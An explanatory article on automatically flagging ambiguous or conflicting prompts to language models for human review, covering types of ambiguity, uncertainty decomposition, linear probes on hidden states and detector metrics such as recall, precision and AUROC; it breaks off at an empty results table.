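# Automated flagging of ambiguous or conflicting prompts for human review

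## The problem and the parts of a flagging system

Automated flagging picks out the requests to a language model that a person should look at before anyone relies on the answer. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it normally returns a fluent reply whether or not the request had one clear meaning. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" as its example of a risky query to a medical assistant. The question doesn't mention the person's age, medical conditions or other medicines. The answer is usually yes for a healthy adult with a headache, but usually no for someone who has a stomach ulcer, takes blood thinners or is late in pregnancy. An assistant that replies with the standard adult dose has in effect assumed that the person is a healthy adult, without showing that assumption in its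 reply.

A prompt is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. This one is ambiguous because it leaves out a needed detail. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite medical exam questions in vaguer words, and four open models answered the vague versions less accurately. When the researchers restored the clear wording of the questions their detector flagged, accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average. This test is generous because a real user who answers a follow-up question rarely supplies everything an exam writer would.

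Other prompts fail because nobody could satisfy them. In a conflicting prompt, the instructions cannot all be followed or the supplied facts cannot all be true. The conflict can lie within the user's message or between that message and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the organisation deploying the model places before it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an email that must contain exactly five sentences and, a few lines later, at least ten. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote the email without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, pointed it out and asked which version the user wanted. Most responses in the study did not mention the conflict. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases, and even Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the highest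 alert rate in the comparison, alerted the user in only 45%. Newer models may do better, but a user cannot tell from a smooth answer whether the prompt contained a conflict.

### One prompt, from question to referral

Liu and colleagues describe a case that passes through most of the stages of a flagging system. A user told a medical assistant about a red, itchy rash on one arm and asked how to treat it. After the underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B, processed the message, but before it wrote a reply, an attached detector computed an ambiguity score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the score was above the threshold of 0.5, the system didn't answer the question and instead asked for the user's age, how long the rash had lasted, other symptoms, medical history, current medicines and recent exposures. The user replied that the rash had appeared the day before, after they used a new scented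 lotion, and that there was no pain, swelling or fever. The new message scored 0.39, so the model recommended hydrocortisone cream, with an antihistamine tablet if the itching was severe.

The second message still gave no age, medical history or current medicines, though the system had asked for all three, but the score fell below the threshold anyway. Liu and colleagues caution that their detector responds to how a question is worded and cannot establish whether the medical facts behind it are complete or correct. The rash case is a small example of this.

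Their system either answers or asks the user. A system with human review has a third option at the same point, referral, which sends the flagged prompt to a reviewer, such as a pharmacist, before anyone delivers the answer or acts on it. Referral makes most sense when the user cannot settle the matter, for example because two of the operator's instructions conflict or the model is processing a batch of documents with no user present. Most research on detecting unclear prompts stops at a score or a question to the user, so evidence about referral has to come largely from other kinds of system. The main alternative is direct human oversight, in which people inspect, approve or audit the model's work without a detector choosing the cases.

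### What the detector reads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of calculation stages called layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from the tokens before it. The list that a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state, or activation. In the models Liu and colleagues tested, each hidden state has several thousand numbers. The individual numbers may mean nothing to a human reader, but their overall pattern can differ consistently between clear and vague questions.

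After the last layer the model computes one number, zᵢ, for every token i in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities are the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the model draws the next token from these probabilities, which interfaces usually report as logarithms, or "logprobs". The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. If "Yes" and "No" are almost equally likely as the first word of a reply about ibuprofen, that hints at a problem. If "Yes" and "Sure" are equally likely, the difference is only in wording. This is one reason token probabilities are a rough guide to ambiguity.

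A detector can produce its score before any answer exists because the model must process the entire prompt before it can write a first word. At that moment every layer already holds a hidden state for every token of the prompt, and the state of the final token draws on everything before it. The detector in the rash case is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from hidden states. It takes the final token's hidden state **a** from one chosen layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results to a constant b:

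score = σ(**w**·**a** + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights **w** come from training on questions labeled "clear" or "ambiguous". The most informative layer varies by model. It was layer 32, the last, for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 9 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. The probe adds one multiplication and no extra text, so in tests by Liu and colleagues, answering a question with it took between 1.05 and 1.22 seconds, depending on the model. Methods that compare several answers from the model took between 10 and 35 seconds.

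All of this requires access to the model's internals. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, distinguishes white-box methods, which use hidden states, token probabilities or the model's parameters, from black-box methods, which use only finished responses. Anyone who runs a model with published weights can use white-box methods, as can the company that owns a closed model. A hospital that rents a closed model through a commercial interface usually cannot. Most such interfaces expose neither token probabilities nor hidden states, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). Wang and Zhang (2026) give the same restriction as the reason for studying black-box methods in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

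Token probabilities are somewhat easier to get than hidden states. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned some token probabilities on request, typically for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. Access is more limited for the leading closed models. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Google supplies the top 20 and that Anthropic has never supplied any. OpenAI's support depends on the model. Its developer reference still lists an option for returning them, but AI SDK's *OpenAI*, a third-party programming guide, warns that GPT-6 and later models do not support it. Customers of these companies can use a detector based on hidden states only if the provider runs one. Otherwise, they can use an estimator that does not need access to the model's internals, such as the one that Hayes,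 Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained on the responses of seven models to predict whether an answer is correct.

### How to score a detector

Suppose that 100 prompts arrive, of which 20 are ambiguous or conflicting ("problem prompts") and 80 are sound. An imaginary detector gives each prompt one of four scores:

| Detector's score | Problem prompts | Sound prompts | Share that are problem prompts |
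|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 59 | 2% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 20% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the 24 prompts in the top two rows. A flag means only that a prompt may be ambiguous or conflicting, and 16 of these 24 flags are right. Recall, the share of problem prompts that the detector flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound prompts that it flags, is 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 16 of 24, or 67%. Precision affects reviewers most directly because the flagged prompts are the ones they have to read.

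Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming prompts that really are ambiguous or conflicting. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to check each prompt for conflicts and to ask before proceeding, it asked about 96 of 100 prompts that contained one conflict and about 40 of 100 that contained none. Recall was therefore 96%, the false-alarm rate was 40%, and precision on this evenly split set was 71%. If only one prompt in ten had contained a conflict, the same two rates would have given a precision of 21%, or about four needless questions for every useful one. Researchers commonly test on evenly split sets, as Liu and colleagues do by pairing every clear question with a vague counterpart.

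Recall, false alarms and precision all change with the threshold, and setting it depends as much on reviewers' workload as on accuracy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random problem prompt above a random sound one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, which give an AUROC of 0.92. Hayes and colleagues' outside estimator reached 0.862 on new answers from the seven models it had trained on, but it ranks correct answers against incorrect ones, and a model can answer a clear question wrongly.

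AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.92. Calibration is the agreement between a detector's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The imaginary detector is poorly calibrated in its second row, where it gives a score of 0.7 but half of the prompts are sound. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between score and frequency over all the prompts, and here it is 0.10. In practice, a detector can rank prompts well and still be badly calibrated. On one of Liu and colleagues' test sets, made of questions from medical specialties absent from the training data, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.9987 and a calibration error of 0.25. It almost always scored vague questions above clear ones, but a score of 0.6 could have been far from a 60% chance of ambiguity.

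### How often unclear requests cause trouble

The base rate in ordinary use is hard to estimate. The largest body of evidence here is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study of 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's chat website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic used a language model to label each one according to the researchers' questions, then gave them the totals.

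The study found friction in 49.7% of conversations, counting anything that slows the user's progress, from a vague request to a wrong answer to a round of clarifying questions. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6% of these conversations, mostly because it could not do something or made something up. A request that said too little caused it in another 18.8%. The largest group, 42.0%, combined the two, with the user leaving something out and the model then misreading what was there. An underspecified request therefore played some part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or roughly 30% of all conversations.

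That 30% is only a rough estimate of how common ambiguous prompts are. It counts conversations, each containing many prompts, and the breakdown has no category for conflicting instructions. The labels are also less reliable than the sample size suggests. Shao and colleagues tuned each labelling instruction on ten conversations from a public dataset until agreement with human labels on those ten rose from 56% to 100%, and they could not check the labels on the Anthropic data. The sample comes from one company's chat product and leaves out its agents, the tools that carry out longer tasks with less supervision. Friction can also be labelled only if it shows in the conversation. If the assistant guesses wrong about the ibuprofen patient and the patient thanks it and leaves, the conversation shows no friction.

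Much of the trouble that surfaced was resolved without a third party. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, and where they corrected the misunderstanding directly, 61.8% of conversations ended productively. Referring those cases to a reviewer would mostly have added delay. Referral is easier to justify where an error would be serious, and there the study's findings on prompt specificity give some reason for concern. On a six-point scale of how specific users' prompts were, the most common score was 2. Conversations about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings, averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones, but their prompts scored only 1.21 times as high for specificity.

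## Ambiguity, conflict and lack of knowledge

The ibuprofen question leaves out a fact about the person asking. Prompts can also cause problems because a word has two meanings or no sharp boundary, because two instructions conflict, or because the model doesn't know the answer to a clear question. A flagging system has to distinguish these cases, since a user can say which team they meant by an ambiguous name but usually can't supply a fact that only a specialist knows.

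### Four ways a question can go wrong

In the narrow sense, a word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives the example "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" The Giants could be the football team or the baseball team, and the user can clarify by naming one.

A vague word has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) give the example of "tall", which refers to one property but sets no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Two careful readers asked to list the tall players in a squad could agree on what the word means and still return different lists. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm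 must still decide which remarks are bad enough to count. A vague prompt counts as ambiguous when two reasonable cutoffs lead to different answers.

The user often has no authority to decide what an ambiguous term covers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue under a state law against books that depict "sex acts". The employee who typed the prompt could explain what the district wanted, but it was up to legislators and courts to decide what the statute meant.

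The third case is missing context. "What's the capital?" has no answer until someone names a country. The user can usually do so, but Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that while users can usually say what task they have in mind, they may not know a missing fact either. For example, a patient who asks about ibuprofen may not know that one of their tablets is a blood thinner.

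A question can be clear but too hard for a model to answer. For example, "Is the ten-thousandth digit of pi after the decimal point odd or even?" has one reading and one answer, but a model that cannot run a calculation has to guess. Asking the user what they meant would not help.

It is hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from an unclear question or from a gap in the model's knowledge. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by rewriting questions. A language model first sorted 3,824 questions from four public test sets, and labelled between 16% and 53% of each set "underspecified", a category that covers ambiguity, vagueness and missing context. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote those questions with access to the reference answers, and each answered the other's rewrites. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the reference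 answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini's from 38.8% to 50.0%. Many of the original errors therefore evidently came from the wording of the questions rather than from missing knowledge. These gains are an upper limit, because the rewriting model had access to the reference answers. The remaining errors are not all gaps in knowledge either, since the classifier still labelled between 14% and 36% of the rewritten questions underspecified.

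Asked the question in the paper's title, GPT-4o answered Leicester City, a club that has played in the English second division, which is named the Championship. The reference answer was Manchester City, a first-division club, so GPT-4o's answer is wrong only if "championship" is read more loosely than as the name of the second division.

### Where a conflict lies

Two instructions conflict only if no reply can satisfy both. "Be brief" and "be thorough" are in tension, but a good writer can find a compromise. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, applies a stricter test. Each of its conflicts concerns a setting that can take only one value, and its builders had to explain in writing why the options were mutually exclusive. They also rejected scenarios in which one option was clearly the sensible choice for the task, since a model could then pick it without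 deciding between the instructions.

Once a conflict is real, its location largely determines who could settle it:

| Where the conflict lies | Example | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one user's instructions | Exactly five sentences, and at least ten | The user |
| Between system prompt and user | The operator requires English only, and the user asks for French only | The operator, unless it has already set an order of priority |
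| Between two supplied documents | Two clinic letters give different doses of the same drug | The letters' authors, or a clinician with the patient's record |
| Between a document and the model's training | A new price list contradicts the prices the model learned | Someone who can check which prices are current |

Researchers usually create conflicts by hand. To create conflicts within one user's message, He and colleagues appended clashing requirements, one at a time, to 100 instructions that had no contradictions, which gave 864 test prompts. *OctoBench* (2026), a test for coding agents, has 32 tasks in which two of three sources contradict each other: the system prompt, the user's request and the project's documentation. The documentation brings in another party, the project's maintainers. If a user asks for something the documentation forbids, the user may not be the right person to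 decide.

Some conflicts between documents can't be resolved quickly. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The collapse of Roman institutions supports a yes, while Islamic and Carolingian achievements support a no. A historian could explain the disagreement, but the best answer would probably report both sides.

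A clash with the model's training differs from the other three because the prompt itself may be consistent, and so not strictly a conflicting prompt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting error as a model relying on what it learned in training and disregarding the supplied text. A reviewer who sees only the prompt would find nothing wrong with it, so a useful referral would also have to include the conflicting fact the model recalled.

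*Position, Role or Label?* records whether a reply flags a conflict, hedges or doesn't mention it, because a model can flag a conflict and still go ahead with one of the options without resolving it.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have older terms for part of this distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, as when the question is ambiguous, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with the digit of pi, and more or better training data could reduce it.

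The usual measure of total uncertainty is entropy. If x is the prompt, y a possible answer and p(y|x) the probability that the model gives that answer, then

H(p(y|x)) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the result is in bits. A model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If it splits evenly between the two, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two answers.

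Staliūnaitė and colleagues quote a question from a public dataset: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers, depending on whether the user means a puzzle or a learning disability. A model that splits evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit. So does a model that splits evenly between "odd" and "even" when asked about a digit of pi. Someone who sees only the entropy can't tell whether to ask the user what they meant or look up the digit.

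In theory a calculation can separate the two. Imagine several models with different parameters θ, all of them plausible given the training data. Kang and colleagues set out the standard decomposition, which in simplified notation is

H(p(y|x)) = E_θ[H(p(y|x,θ))] + I(y;θ|x)

The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It measures how much the models disagree with each other and stands for epistemic uncertainty. With two equally plausible models, the two questions might come out like this:

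| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up letters | Anagram 50%, dyslexia 50% | Anagram 50%, dyslexia 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Digit of pi | Odd 100% | Even 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An organisation normally deploys only one model, however, so there are no other models to compare its answers with. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the epistemic term is then zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric. If the model splits evenly on the digit of pi, the formula treats the question as inherently uncertain, although the digit is fixed. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) say in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information for models of this size, so they use a gradient-based approximation. *Decomposing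 Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method that uses a single model but varies the prompt. It generates several clarified versions of the prompt and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of ambiguity.

Total uncertainty can also be low when a question is ambiguous. If the model always answers "anagram", its entropy is zero and the score does not reflect the second meaning. Consistent with this, *MAQA* (2024) reports that uncertainty scores lost less accuracy on ambiguous questions than on questions that explicitly ask for several answers. The paper's explanation is that most ambiguous questions still appear to have a single answer. However, in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that scores that worked well on unambiguous questions performed almost at random on ambiguous ones.

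### Is the two-way division too crude?

Kirchhof and colleagues object that the division between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty doesn't hold once a model can ask questions. Ambiguity is supposed to be irreducible, but a chatbot can reduce it by asking the user which Giants they mean. If the chatbot stops asking, the remaining uncertainty becomes irreducible again. The classification therefore depends on how the designer has decided to handle the uncertainty.

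Researchers also disagree about the definitions. In the pi example, two models are certain of opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined by the number of models still plausible, because only two are left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with a wide range of methods in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates were measuring nearly the same thing.

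There is some evidence that training can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts. On a dataset that recorded disagreement between annotators, the models' aleatoric estimates correlated with that disagreement at 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative. Without such records, the estimates did not track human disagreement. These models also don't write free text as a language model does.

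Other researchers also divide uncertainty into types, but use more than two. *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls the two-way division "too crude" and traces uncertainty to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding step that turns those probabilities into text. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses three sources: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. These three are probably enough for human review. Ambiguity requires a reviewer who knows what the user or operator wants, and a knowledge gap requires one who knows the subject. Decoding randomness needs no reviewer, because the operator can sample again or reduce the randomness.

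Kirchhof and colleagues would rather have a model describe the competing possibilities in words than report a number. But they accept that a number is better when another program has to apply a threshold, as a flagging system does. A reviewer could reasonably want both, so that the system uses the score to select cases for review and attaches a description of the possible readings to each one.

### Using ambiguity to predict errors

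If uncertainty means different things for clear and ambiguous questions, information about ambiguity should make an uncertainty score more useful. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with five open models and three sets of questions. Each model gave one main answer and ten randomly sampled answers to each question, and the researchers computed six uncertainty measures from them. In the baseline, a small neural network used these measures to predict whether the main answer was wrong.

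The researchers then trained a separate model to estimate the probability â that a question was ambiguous. In one of their two designs, this estimate controls the balance between two error predictors:

ĉ = (1 − â)·E_u + â·E_a

Here ĉ is the final error score, E_u comes from a predictor for unambiguous questions, and E_a comes from a predictor for ambiguous ones. The other design raises or lowers the baseline's error score according to â.

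The main metric was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score picks out the answers to withhold. It is 0 if the score ranks answers randomly and 1 if it ranks them perfectly. The results below are for Qwen3-14B with the two-predictor design. The AmbigQA dataset contains ambiguous and clear questions, and TriviaQA contains quiz questions.

| Uncertainty measure | AmbigQA, alone | AmbigQA, with ambiguity | TriviaQA, alone | TriviaQA, with ambiguity |
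|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread of answers by meaning) | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| All six measures together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.795 |

Adding ambiguity helped in every row, but the gain over all six measures together was only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA. The researchers acknowledge that these scores may be optimistic because they chose their settings on the same questions they used to report the results.

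Ambiguity alone may not explain the improvement. The ambiguity estimate was fairly weak for this model, with an AUROC of 0.728 on AmbigQA and 0.622 on TriviaQA. Yet for semantic entropy it helped more than the true labels, which raised the ratio only to 0.471 and 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may also have picked up something else about the questions, such as their difficulty.

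In one of the study's examples, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has could answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave the answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. Including ambiguity lowered that to 0.0%, because the study accepts an answer that fits any valid reading. Every model scored 100% on the study's yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence for the same reason. But 256 would still be a poor answer for a user who wanted 21. A system that referred only likely errors to human reviewers would miss this prompt, so it needs to treat the ambiguity score as a separate reason for referral.

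### How AmbigQA and SituatedQA label questions

Much of the research on detecting ambiguity relies on two datasets, both built from questions that people typed into Google. For AmbigQA, annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question. If they found more than one, they wrote a more specific version of the question for each answer. For example, the answer to "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" is mafic rock for the oceanic crust and granite for the continental crust, so a clear version of the question specifies which crust is meant.

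An ambiguous question can have many readings. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA had 2,460 clear versions, or about 4.3 each. *ASQA* (2022), a dataset also built from AmbigQA, reports between 2 and 46 per question.

*SituatedQA* (2021) focuses more narrowly on questions whose answers depend on when or where they are asked. The researchers identified such questions in existing datasets, then had crowdworkers supply other times or places and the corresponding answers. To illustrate, "Who is the prime minister?" would be incomplete until a place and time are added, as in "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 2010?"

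In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) turned both datasets into pairs of ambiguous and clear questions. Their probes classified more than 90% of the test questions correctly, although they could have done so by detecting the added detail in the clear versions.

The two datasets give very different base rates. Of AmbigQA's 14,042 questions, 7,207 (51%) seemed ambiguous to at least one annotator. SituatedQA found that about 16.5% of the questions in the same source collection depended on time or place. Anyone estimating how many prompts a flagging system will catch therefore has to decide first what counts as ambiguous.

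### Hard cases

Some prompts are ambiguous on their own but clear in context. After ten messages about baseball, a question about the Giants has only one reasonable reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition, as does the word "reasonable" in the definition of an ambiguous prompt. A detector that reads only the last message could still flag the question. Test sets make this mistake more likely because they usually present each question without the surrounding conversation.

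Other ambiguities are harmless. "Is a sonnet longer than a haiku?" could refer to lines or syllables, but the answer is yes either way, so the prompt doesn't count as ambiguous here. In longer tasks, harmless ambiguities are harder to identify in advance. *LHAW* (2026), a study of missing information in agents' instructions, runs agents on the incomplete task and compares the outcomes. It classifies an omission as outcome-critical if the agents consistently fail without the missing detail, and otherwise as divergent or benign. The classification partly depends on the agents, because one that guesses well can make a dangerous omission look benign.

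Annotators also disagree about whether a question is ambiguous. One question in AmbigQA asks when the First World War broke out, and Huang and colleagues note that "broke out" could have a political or a military sense. Many readers wouldn't notice the difference. Huang and colleagues compared several existing models on labelled questions to choose their classifier. They left AmbigQA out of the main set because its annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds, and took only uncontroversial examples from it for a smaller, hand-checked set. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the cases where a reviewer's judgement would matter most. A dataset could keep those cases and record how many annotators saw a second reading.

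These cases suggest that whether a prompt is ambiguous depends on who reads it and for what purpose. A pharmacist with the patient's record may find the ibuprofen question clear, but a model without the record should not. Both senses of "broke out" give 1914, which is enough for a school timeline that shows only years, but a diplomatic historian may need the exact day. Zhang and colleagues include a reader in their definition of ambiguity, describing it as something a person should be able to detect, for instance because the question would naturally lead them to ask for clarification.

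A detector needs fixed labels, but nobody can list every possible reader, so a developer can base the labels on one kind of reader and one task. AmbigQA's labels reflect the judgement of someone who has Wikipedia but knows nothing about the user. A hospital would do better to have its own pharmacists label a sample of real questions, using the same patient information that the model receives.

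## Detecting ambiguity from a model's hidden states

A developer with a few hundred prompts labelled clear or ambiguous can train a detector on a language model's hidden states without changing the model. The detector is usually a linear probe, which gives each number in the hidden state a fixed weight. In two studies from 2025 and 2026, linear probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones far better than methods based on the model's answers. Later in 2026, other researchers found that probes trained on one kind of prompt often failed on another, and that accurate flags did not reliably lead to better answers.

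### Training a linear probe

The training prompts should differ as little as possible except in ambiguity, so researchers usually work with pairs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Who was the president in 1989?" and the same question with "in Russia" added. The developer runs each prompt through the model without generating a reply and records the hidden states at one layer.

A prompt with T tokens has T hidden states at that layer, but the probe needs a single list of numbers. Liu and colleagues keep only the final token's hidden state, while Zhang and colleagues take the average:

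**h** = (**h**₁ + **h**₂ + … + **h**_T) / T

An average of the hidden states across the prompt's tokens, unlike the final token's state, includes states the model computed before it reached the end of the question. The average may also vary with the prompt's length, because an unusually large value at one token affects it less when there are more tokens.

The probe then computes score = σ(**w**·**h** + b). Suppose that a hidden state has only three numbers, **h** = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1), and that the probe has weights **w** = (1.5, −0.5, 0.9) and constant b = −1.6. Then

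**w**·**h** + b = (1.5 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × −0.2) + (0.9 × 1.1) − 1.6 = 0.69

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.69)) ≈ 0.67

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags this prompt. The score crosses 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum crosses zero, so the boundary between flagged and unflagged prompts is flat. This is why the probe is called linear.

Training finds the weights by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy. If u is 1 for an ambiguous prompt and 0 for a clear one, the penalty is

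L = −u ln(score) − (1 − u) ln(1 − score)

For a score of 0.67, the penalty is 0.41 if the prompt is ambiguous and 1.10 if it is clear. After each prompt, a simple training procedure multiplies (u − score) by a small step size, then adds the result to b and the result times **h** to the weights. If the prompt in the example is ambiguous and the step size is 0.1, the weights become about (1.53, −0.51, 0.94), b becomes −1.57, and the prompt's score rises to 0.69. The procedure repeats this over all the training prompts until the penalty stops falling.

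A real hidden state is much longer, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhang and colleagues trained on only 800 prompts. A linear classifier with more weights than training prompts can nearly always fit its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* by shuffling the labels before training. The resulting probes had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on new prompts, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

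The developer also has to choose which layer to probe. The sound way is to train a probe at every layer, compare the probes on a held-out set of prompts, and test the best one on a further set, because choosing the layer on the final test set overstates the probe's accuracy. The best layer is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all three of their models, including Llama-3.1-8B, for which Liu and colleagues chose layer 32. An operator who switches models therefore has to repeat the training and the search.

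### A signal in one to three numbers

Zhang and colleagues tested probes on layer 14 of three open models, using AmbigQA and SituatedQA with 400 training questions and 1,000 test questions in each class. The probes classified 91% to 97% of the test questions correctly. Methods that prompted the model to judge or clarify the same questions scored 47% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then looked for the part of the hidden state that carried the signal. By "neuron" they mean one position in the list of numbers. They ranked the positions by the size of the probe's weights, added random noise to the highest-ranked ones and watched how far accuracy fell. For two models, noise in a single position did most of the damage, and for the third it took three positions. They trained new probes on those positions alone, with these results:

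| Model | Positions kept | AmbigQA, all positions | AmbigQA, kept positions | SituatedQA, all positions | SituatedQA, kept positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

The same positions ranked highest for both datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset also worked on the other. Zhang and colleagues call these positions ambiguity-encoding neurons and take the transfer as evidence of a general signal. But the two datasets are closely related, and the detail added to the clear versions in each could explain both the transfer and the high accuracy.

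The researchers ran the small probes on 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA to measure how often they flag clear questions. The probes flagged between 1.5% and 11.3%, depending on the model and the training set. Some of these flags may be right, since most but not all TriviaQA questions are unambiguous. The Gemma probe trained on AmbigQA flagged 10.8% of the quiz questions. At that rate, if one question in ten were ambiguous and the probe caught 92% of those (its overall accuracy on AmbigQA), slightly more than half of the flags sent to reviewers would be wrong.

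Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the neurons would change the models' behaviour. They took ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly, and shifted the hidden states towards those of questions on which the models had asked for clarification or declined. Shifting only the one to three positions made the models stop answering 12% to 52% of the questions, and shifting all positions raised this to between 54% and 93%. The one to three positions therefore have some influence on whether a model answers, but the replies don't always show that the model found a second reading. For example, when asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, the altered Gemma model replied that it had no access to real-time information.

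### AU-Probe and vague medical questions

The detector in the rash case is called AU-Probe, where AU stands for "aleatoric uncertainty". To train and test it, Liu and colleagues built CV-MedBench, a set of medical exam questions in clear and vague versions. They took the clear questions from three public collections and prompted GPT-4o to rewrite each one in up to three ways: leaving out context, using less specific words, or adding a mild contradiction. In one example, a 60-year-old diabetic man with a foot ulcer, fever and chills becomes a man with an infected foot wound who "feels unwell".

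GPT-4o selected which changes to make. Two people checked 200 of the rewritten questions and judged 96% of them to be genuinely ambiguous. The label is somewhat mixed, because contradictions make a question conflicting rather than ambiguous. Liu and colleagues do not report results separately for the three kinds of change, so the scores do not show how well the probe detects contradictions.

The test sets contain 5,029 questions, each in both versions. MedQA and MedMCQA cover common medical subjects and also supplied the training questions. MedExQA covers specialties absent from training, such as occupational therapy. The table shows AU-Probe's AUROC on each set and the range of AUROCs across the three sets for two alternatives. One is semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, and the other is a prompt that asks the model how clear the question is.

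| Model | AU-Probe, MedQA | AU-Probe, MedMCQA | AU-Probe, MedExQA | Semantic entropy | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
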